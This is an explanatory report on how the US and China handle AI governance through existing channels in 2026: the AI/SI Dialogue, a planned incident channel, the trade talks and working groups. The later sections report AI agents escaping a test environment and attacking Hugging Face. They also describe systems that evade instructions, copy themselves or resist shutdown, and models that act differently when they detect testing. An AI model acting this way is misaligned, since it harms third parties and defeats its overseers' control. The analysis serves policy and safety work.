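# Handling AI Governance Through Existing US-China Dialogues and Working Groups

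## The channels the two governments already have

AI governance covers the rules, tests and agreements through which governments and companies control how people build and use AI systems. The United States and China each do this at home. No treaty or joint organisation connects their efforts, but the two governments talk regularly about other things: tariffs, scientific research, drug trafficking, the conduct of warships and aircraft that come close to one another. On 20 September 2026 the heads of their trade talks met in New York, and their teams held a dialogue on AI at the same round, as Caixin reported in *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Within days Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish a standing arrangement for such exchanges, the AI Dialogue. (The American name for it is the Super Intelligence, or SI, Dialogue.)

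### Summits, dialogues, working groups and hotlines

At a summit, the two presidents can settle a dispute that their ministries have argued over for months, and officials on both sides then have to act on the result. But the leaders have little time together. Their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the agenda ranged from farm exports to Iran. In an hour, two leaders can do little more than name a subject and tell their officials to work on it. Xi made roughly this point in Shenzhen when he said that communication between the two sides' teams had to keep up, according to the official Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. The meeting was the leaders' third of the year, and Ng expected a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December. That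 pace is unusual. Trump's trip to Beijing in May was the first by a US president since 2017, as the White House noted in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

A dialogue is a recurring conversation between officials on a stated subject. Each side explains what it is doing and what worries it about the other, and neither side has to sign anything. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of September results, gives the purpose of the AI Dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". Some officials want it to stay that modest. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

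A working group is a narrower and more regular channel. It is a standing group of officials with a defined subject, which meets between the leaders' or ministers' meetings and reports to them. When several working groups report to one high-level meeting, the whole arrangement is called a combined dialogue. The naval talks are a good example of a mature working group. Officers from both militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), they reviewed how well the two sides had followed their rules for close encounters over the past year, discussed improvements, and set the agenda for their 2027 working group meetings. Such rules are confidence-building measures,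 which are modest, usually non-binding steps that make it less likely that one side misreads the other.

A hotline lets the two governments communicate between scheduled meetings. The equipment is easy to set up, but a hotline works only if each side has a point of contact, meaning a named office that must send, receive and answer messages. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese military specialist said that regular talks reduce miscalculation, while emergency communication keeps an incident that has already happened from escalating. The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September is for emergency communication. It would let one government warn the other about a serious event involving an AI system.

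All of these are official talks, which diplomats call track 1. Because officials can commit their governments, they mostly speak from positions their colleagues have cleared in advance. Unofficial talks (track 2) involve only outside experts, who can suggest ideas and freely drop them but can't commit their governments to anything. Semi-official talks (track 1.5) include both officials and outside experts, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity.

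In practice, the labels fit only loosely. On 12 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's International Department hosted a US-China party dialogue in Beijing. According to CCTV News' *中美这场最新对话传递怎样信号？* (2026), the American participants came from political parties, strategic studies and business, while the Chinese participants came from government departments, local governments, think tanks and universities. The dialogue was at least semi-official for the Chinese and, going by that list, closer to unofficial for the Americans. A Chinese official could take a message back to their government, but there may have been no American official present to do the same.

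### From a summit sentence to a working group

Farm trade went the whole way in 2026, and the dates are public.

1. The leaders agree on a sentence. At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a Board of Trade, a body for trade in non-sensitive goods.
2. Somebody senior takes charge of it. The board went under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, the talks that the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier have led since May 2025.
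3. The leaders come back to it. In September they endorsed the work on the board and told their teams to carry it out.
4. The new body meets. The board held its first session by video on 13 November, as the Chinese Ministry of Commerce announced in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agricultural working group to hold first meeting soon* (2026).
5. Specialists take over a part of the subject. The board's agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the event covered in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026).

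The whole process took about six months, with both presidents pushing it and wanting a deal on the subject. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chip export controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy.

Between those public dates, officials write a mandate that sets out what the group may discuss and to whom it reports. Each side draws up a list of members and gets its own ministries to accept it, and then the two sides agree on a date. Little of this reaches the public. The report on the agricultural group's first meeting is a single sentence that lists the place and days but no names or agenda.

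An announcement that such a body is operating doesn't always mean it has met. The White House said in late September that the Board of Trade had gone into operation that week, according to the Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese ministry's dates put the board's first meeting seven weeks later. Both can be true if "operation" means that an office exists, but a meeting is better evidence that the board is working.

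AI has gone through some of the same steps. The leaders agreed in May to start government talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and the first exchange followed in September. After the May summit, DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, gathered specialists for its forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They were cautious about how much the newly announced channels would deliver. AI still lacks the middle steps of the process, a mandate and a list of people.

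### Who does what in Washington and Beijing

On the American side, the White House's National Security Council staff prepare the president's meetings and try to hold the departments to one position. They run no programmes of their own, so a department has to carry out whatever they agree. The Treasury leads the economic talks, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, has also become the main American voice on the AI Dialogue and its alert channel (see The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The State Department runs the embassies and handles general diplomacy. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American firms may sell to China. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. The Office of the US Trade Representative negotiates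 on tariffs and market access, and the Pentagon talks to the Chinese military.

In Beijing, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who ranks above the ministers, is the central figure on the economy. The Ministry of Commerce handles the trade talks day to day and administers China's export controls, including those on rare earths. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles diplomacy. The Ministry of Science and Technology manages research policy and international scientific exchanges, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip, software and telecoms industries. The Cyberspace Administration writes most of the rules for AI services available to the Chinese public. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

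These two lists do not match, partly because the governments divide responsibilities differently. China's Ministry of Commerce does work that Washington splits between the Commerce Department and the Trade Representative. The US also has no equivalent of a vice premier, which helps explain why He Lifeng sits opposite two cabinet-level officials, Bessent and the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. And in China the Communist Party makes the larger decisions, so a minister may have less power than the title suggests to a foreigner. The standard example is the defence minister, who commands no troops and mainly represents the military abroad, whereas the US Secretary of Defense is in the chain of command. The Cyberspace Administration is both a government regulator and, under a second name, the office of a party commission.

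The fit is worse for AI because no single body on either side is responsible for it. In September, a reporter asked for China's comment on Washington's use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China respected the American wording (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). But the AI exchange itself had taken place days earlier during the trade consultations, under the vice premier, according to the headline and summary of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both leaders brought up AI at the Shenzhen summit. Among the Chinese officials present, Yang and Wang name Xi's chief of staff, the foreign minister, the vice premier and the party chief of the host province, but nobody from the Cyberspace Administration or the technology ministries.

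This can delay answers to technical questions. If a Chinese trade official asks the Treasury how American laboratories test a model before release, the Treasury has to ask Commerce. If the Americans ask He Lifeng's team how a Chinese company reports a dangerous failure, the team has to ask the Cyberspace Administration or the Ministry of Industry. Unless officials from those agencies are in the delegation, the answer has to wait until the next meeting.

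### The channels in December 2026

The table lists the official channels most relevant to where AI talks could go. Two entries are closer to promises than working channels. The militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese list of September results. EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) noted that public statements about the AI incident channel did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The second exchange of the AI Dialogue was due in November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month.

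| Channel | Subject | US lead | Chinese lead | Rank | Founded | Meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings | Whole relationship | President | President | Heads of state | No founding act | Yes: May, September and November 2026 |
| Economic and trade consultation mechanism | Tariffs, market access, export disputes | Treasury Secretary, with the Trade Representative | Vice premier for economic affairs | Cabinet, vice premier | 2025 | Yes: New York, September 2026 |
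| Board of Trade | Non-sensitive goods | Economic and trade team | Economic and trade team | Officials | 2026 | Yes: 13 November 2026, by video |
| Agricultural working group | Farm trade | Board of Trade members | Board of Trade members | Officials | 2026 | Yes: 23–24 November 2026 |
| AI Dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI | Treasury Secretary | Vice premier's trade team | Officials | 2026 | First exchange September 2026; second due November |
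| AI incident channel | Warnings of serious AI events | No office named | No office named | Not set | Agreed 2026 | No sign of operation yet |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Safety at sea and in the air | Indo-Pacific Command | Navy | Senior officers | 1998 | Yes: 18–20 November 2026 |
| Military crisis-communication memorandum | Preventing and handling crises | Pentagon | Military under the Central Military Commission | Not set | Agreed in principle 2026 | Not yet: text to be concluded |
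| Counter-narcotics cooperation | Drugs and the chemicals used to make them | Drug and law-enforcement agencies | Ministry of Public Security | Officials | 2024 | Active: joint cases and arrests in 2026 |
| Science and technology agreement | Joint research | State Department and White House science office | Ministry of Science and Technology | Officials | 1979 | In force; absent from the September 2026 results |

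### An existing channel or a separate one

The main argument for placing AI in a channel that already works is that the people leading it know each other, have a date for their next meeting, and can reach their presidents. A new body would need months to get that far, if it got there at all. *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) names Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng as the leads of the trade talks, and the same three took part in the New York talks sixteen months later. Beijing also seems to value the trade channel for its own sake. Scholars interviewed for Lianhe Zaobao's *习特三会同意制定中美建设性战略稳定关系行动计划* (2026) expect Trump to face tighter limits at home after the Republican losses in the midterm elections, and think China therefore hopes to maintain contact through the leaders' understandings and the trade mechanism.

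The argument for a separate channel is that AI talks held in an existing one could get caught up in its other disputes. The trade talks deal with tariffs under a truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, and they are closely connected to the sharpest technology dispute between the two countries, over American limits on AI chips. That invites linkage, where progress on one subject depends on concessions on another. For example, a warning system for AI accidents could be delayed until the two sides agree on a soybean order. An existing channel may also be too narrow. After the May summit the Council on Foreign Relations, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the new boards "a management device" and judged that the Board of Trade's limit to non-sensitive goods seemed to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. The September exchange avoided that limit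 by using the parent mechanism instead of the board.

An existing channel comes with people, meeting dates and access, but also with disputes. For which AI subjects, if any, are the benefits worth the disputes?

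## What the AI talks have done from 2023 to December 2026

In 2024 the United States and China held AI talks as a separate dialogue, which met once and lapsed. In 2026 they began again inside the trade consultations. The evidence for both attempts is mainly each government's short summaries of the meetings (readouts) and interviews in which officials later described what they thought they had agreed.

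### One meeting in Geneva

The first attempt at AI talks began on 15 November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should hold them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recounts that officials took another six months to arrange a meeting. In April 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced that the first government dialogue on AI would go ahead. It was on a five-point list that also covered drug control, maritime affairs and consular business, according to VOV, Vietnam's state radio.

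The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. The Americans sent technology specialists and the Chinese sent diplomats, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* regards as a mismatch. However, China's science and industry ministries, economic planning commission and Cyberspace Administration took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

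The Americans wanted to talk about safety and risk management, and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Sullivan speaks for one side, and a Chinese delegate could say that the Americans refused that day to discuss the subject China had come for.

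The meeting ended without an agreement or a date for the next one. Geopolitechs offers a plausible reason why the two sides talked past each other. Beijing saw the AI talks as one way to support the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks. Raising the largest grievance in the relationship makes sense if the aim is to steady it, but looks like a diversion if the aim is to compare ways of testing models.

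When Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing in August 2024, the two sides agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue and a video call between regional military commanders, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported. The commanders spoke in September, but the AI delegations never met again, and neither government has given a reason. The American election in November left little time, but the commanders' call shows that the two governments could arrange a conversation within weeks when both wanted one. The Geneva meeting had probably given neither side much reason to hurry.

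### The nuclear statement

The one concrete result on AI in this period came from the presidents. At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own readouts.

The Lima commitment is narrower than some later descriptions of it, because it covers only human control over the decision to fire nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that detect a launch, the networks that carry orders and the software that helps staff plan a response. A military could use AI in any of these and still keep the commitment. The statement isn't a treaty, and it didn't set up inspections or a group of officials to work on the details.

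Even so, Sullivan valued the understanding as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". Some Chinese specialists still build on it. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending it to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The AI clauses that the two governments published in September 2026 do not mention the understanding.

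### The gap in 2025

Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to resume the AI dialogue, but it did not do so in 2025. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official AI dialogue was in May 2024. Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

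The two governments held no AI dialogue in 2025, even though they had a working cabinet-level channel for most of the year. The trade consultations began in May, and the presidents met in South Korea in October.

### From the Beijing summit to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs pointed out that the White House had made no matching formal announcement. It is also uncertain what the presidents discussed. American media had named three topics in advance: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by groups outside government. The Wire China noted after the summit that neither government had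 confirmed the list.

By July, Reuters had learned that talks would take place in September and that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. The dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a first meeting might define a few basic terms, such as "frontier model" (quoted by the Washington Examiner).

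A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times was more suspicious. He thought the United States would concede nothing on technology access, wanted an easy political success before the November midterm elections, and would return to containing China more openly afterwards. His forecast has been partly right. Thirteen days after the elections, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips. But Trump travelled to Shenzhen that week and still spoke of cooperation on AI, though he had less electoral reason to do so by then.

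Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first AI exchange in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of the trade consultations. The officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating that channel.

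China's Commerce Ministry gave its own account on 24 September. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, discussed tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards and the extension of the trade truce, and mentioned AI in a single sentence. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), the Chinese version of the statement carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, names He Lifeng and Bessent as the leads for the exchange. These accounts omit who else was in the room for the AI part, how long it lasted and whether anyone brought a paper. There is also no sign that the delegations agreed on a definition of a frontier model.

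### A "first" dialogue, two years after Geneva

The same Commerce Ministry statement accurately called the New York exchange the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) kept that qualification in its subheading, but headlines such as that of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) left it for the article text. American reports called the talks the first under Trump.

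Still, the choice of word is informative, because the two governments had agreed in August 2024 to hold a "second round" and New York could have been that round. Instead the Commerce Ministry restarted the numbering within its own channel. China's Foreign Ministry, which had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, used the dialogue's 2024 name. On 28 September Guo said China was willing to keep in touch with the United States through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI (see Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

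This may just be two ministries describing the same talks in their own terms, or it may mean that they haven't settled which of them is responsible for AI. The people who led the Geneva delegations did not lead in New York, and the published accounts of the New York exchange contain no reference to anything said in Geneva. The New York exchange looks like a fresh start. Officials may have used their notes from 2024, but nobody has said so publicly.

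### The two Washington texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House published its list of the visit's results late that evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists. Each passage is three sentences long, and the two match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together.

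| Point | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
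| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

On the first point, the American text describes the step as finished, while the Chinese text describes it as decided. Both call the November meeting the "next exchange", so both seem to count New York as the previous one. The practical difference is small, though the White House had been just as early to describe the Board of Trade as operating.

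The American and Chinese wordings also differ only slightly on the date. An October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. A meeting in late November would fit the Chinese wording and, on an ordinary reading, the American one. A first follow-up in December would be late under both.

The difference over the name could matter more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and the Foreign Ministry later said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. Each side has since kept its own term. In the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence.

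Trump uses the new term, superintelligence (SI), as a synonym for AI, but researchers usually use it to mean a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. An official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense could conclude that the channel doesn't cover a failure in an ordinary commercial model. Probably nobody intends this, but a one-line definition in the channel's rules would remove the doubt.

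Neither text names a lead official or office, sets a number of meetings per year, or places the dialogue under the trade consultations or anywhere else. Berkowitz observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful about the summit as a whole. He told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that the summit's emphasis on working-level contact looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". However, the September texts did not create a working group for AI.

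### Whose idea of AI talks is it?

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead (see The Straits Times).

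It is therefore odd that a foreign journalist at the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 28 September saw the new arrangement as a Chinese concession. The journalist said that China had long favoured broad multilateral governance, with ethical rules and human control, and had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. The September agreement covered only an exchange of views and a warning channel, which seemed closer to the limited American approach, so the journalist asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance.

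That answer treats the bilateral talks as an addition to the UN process, so China has given up nothing in principle. Some interest in a warning channel has come from China as well as the United States. After the May summit, AI Safety in China summarised the views of another Tsinghua specialist, who thought a sweeping framework unrealistic but listed communication about AI incidents among the narrow steps worth trying.

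### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the talks at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before their release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. Neither subject appeared in the September texts. He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

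These are one government's expectations. He Lifeng has not published a similar list, and the September texts commit China only to an exchange of views. But officials from both countries could show each other actual documents on testing before release, so the speech at least indicates what a useful second meeting might contain. In Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the next talks cover the related subject of what developers must do before they release a system.

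The speech also gives some idea of AI's place among the new channels. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent credited the presidents with creating two new institutions for a more balanced relationship. These were evidently the boards of trade and investment, which he described in some detail. He mentioned the AI Dialogue separately and said much less about its structure.

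### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI are public, and they don't match.

The Chinese readout is the only official text among them. In the version given in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but it is unclear from the readout whether the plan will include AI. The readout contains nothing on military decisions or guardrails.

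The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump, who told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi thought it good to have at least that much, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports the interview and presents this as an agreement in its headline, but Trump described a shared opinion with no content yet. According to the same report, he told the APEC summit that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Neither the September texts nor the Chinese readout supports the claim that the two governments have agreed on guardrails.

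Bessent gave the third account on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He counted an understanding about military AI among the trip's main achievements, but his wording shifted during the interview, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then spoke of barring autonomy for "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

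Officers would have to treat these as different rules. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle. The last covers only the start of a large operation and leaves open what AI systems may do after that. "Involved" is weaker than "control", the word used in Lima, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision.

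Any of Bessent's versions would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for them is much thinner. Both readouts from Lima record the same commitment, whereas the evidence from Shenzhen is a television interview with Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and a Chinese readout with a general line about human control that Xi had already used in September. Xi may well have agreed to something like what Bessent described, since it fits Xi's public statements. Until a Chinese official confirms it or a text appears, it is safer to call it a reported understanding than an agreement.

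The obvious place for Trump and Xi to record any understanding on AI was the "Declaration toward Peace" they issued the same day with President Putin of Russia. In it, the three leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes the contents as UN reform, more refined fuel, limits on international courts and the vow about nuclear war. The summary does not mention AI. Including Russia may have made it harder to agree on a sentence about AI, so the omission doesn't prove that Trump and Xi had no understanding of their own.

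### The November round and the Miami summit

It is not known whether the AI Dialogue held its promised November meeting. Caixin still described the meeting as upcoming on 24 November, after Shenzhen. It could have taken place in the last days of the month, and it could also have taken place without publicity.

A third possibility is that officials will count the Shenzhen summit as the next exchange. Bessent and He Lifeng both attended with their presidents, and Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. The two could have discussed AI on the sidelines. The Chinese readout does not describe such a session, though, and a conversation between two economic officials would be a poor substitute for a meeting where specialists compare how they test models.

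Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, expected the final tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be left to the presidents' meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It listed no AI item for that meeting. If the presidents do discuss AI there, the most useful thing they could publish is a written version of what Bessent says they agreed about military decisions, with the same wording from both governments.

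## Choosing the AI questions and the people to discuss them

The September texts name only one subject for the AI Dialogue, the "risks and benefits" of AI. That could cover anything from bioweapons to homework software, so whoever plans a meeting has to choose a few questions and then find people who can answer them.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sorts the questions into competition and shared risks in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Competition covers chips, computing power, models and export controls. Shared risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The division is useful because each country benefits when the other handles a shared risk well. But a shared risk can still be a poor subject for talks if discussing it reveals too much,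 or if neither side could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

### Serious incidents

If an AI agent that an American company was testing escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would probably suspect American intelligence first. A quick warning would help the bank and might prevent retaliation for an accident. Washington would want the same warning if the agent were Chinese. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. About 700 agents had escaped their test environment, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site.

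A government that sends a warning admits that one of its companies lost control of a system, and the details may show what the system can do. Compliance is also hard to check. According to Huxiu, inspectors and satellites can count nuclear warheads, but outsiders depend on the company involved to tell them how serious an AI accident was. Incidents that cross a border are somewhat easier to check, since the victim may find traces on its own computers.

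Incident reporting is the item with the widest support. On 20 September Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The next day, Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), but it agreed to a channel within the week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting.

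At an October panel covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start by discussing a few incidents of concern, some of them already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. The Hugging Face attack would suit this well because OpenAI has published its own report on it. Officials could go through the report together and say when each government would have wanted a call.

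### Criminal and terrorist misuse

Neither government wants a terrorist group to design a pathogen with a chatbot's help, or a gang to shut down a payment system. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Security Council that countries should start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Biology is the easier half of this item because both countries already belong to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Cyber is harder. The two governments could agree to pursue criminals who use AI, but neither is likely to accept a general rule against AI-assisted hacking, because their own agencies hack foreign networks.

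Talks on misuse can also turn into accusations. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, according to AsiaOne. A Chinese official could answer by quoting Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. According to Roytburg, Delangue told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the July attack, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so it defended itself with an open Chinese model. Beijing promotes open models abroad and would probably resist an American request to restrict their release.

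Each side would have to reveal which requests it thinks a model should refuse. They should not share the detailed test questions, because a good list of questions about pathogens is itself dangerous. Checking is easier here than for most items, at least for open Chinese models, because anyone can download one and see whether it helps with a forbidden request. Chinese testers have less access to closed American models, whose makers mostly don't offer them in China.

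### Loss of human control

A system is out of control if, for example, it evades its operators' instructions, copies itself to other machines or resists shutdown. The Chinese delegation in Geneva treated this danger as nearly theoretical, but Chinese thinking seems to have moved since then. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster's 玉渊谭天 account, cites a person connected with the Chinese negotiators as saying that the two sides left specific issues for November because time was short in September. The first of the three directions it lists for the November talks is a common grading of AI risks. It calls on the two governments to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control.

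On the American side, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same panel as Chan, suggested technical exchanges. These could cover, for example, how to evaluate loss-of-control risks and how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise that they are being tested. He also asked how to build sandboxes (closed environments in which developers run tests) that would contain such models.

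Both countries would gain from better answers, since an escaped system could do damage in either. A shared definition would reveal almost nothing, while a full account of how a sandbox failed could help an attacker. A promise to keep AI under human control is too vague to check, but each side can try a test method on its own models and see whether it works without trusting the people who sent it.

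### Methods for testing models before release

Incident warnings only help after something has gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the talks to turn next to developers' duties before release. Bessent favors a milder step, exchanging good practices. Officials can do that without a new law, but imposing duties on developers would probably require one in the United States. Trump does not want such a law, and on the morning of the September summit he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

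There is a serious case against sharing even the methods. A test of hacking ability consists of hard hacking problems and a way to score the answers, which a developer can also use to train a model to hack better. A test for deceptive behaviour reveals which warning signs the testers look for, so a dishonest developer could train a model to hide them. The discussion may also show each side where the other's models are weak, which is what some supporters of the talks want. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can also hope to learn about weaknesses in American models.

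Testers can share procedures without sharing the contents of their tests. They can explain how they keep a model from recognising a test, how often they repeat the test and who checks the result, while keeping the questions, scores and model private. Researchers have already published much of this procedural information. Sheehan argues that such exchanges could improve safety practices without requiring either side to accept binding limits.

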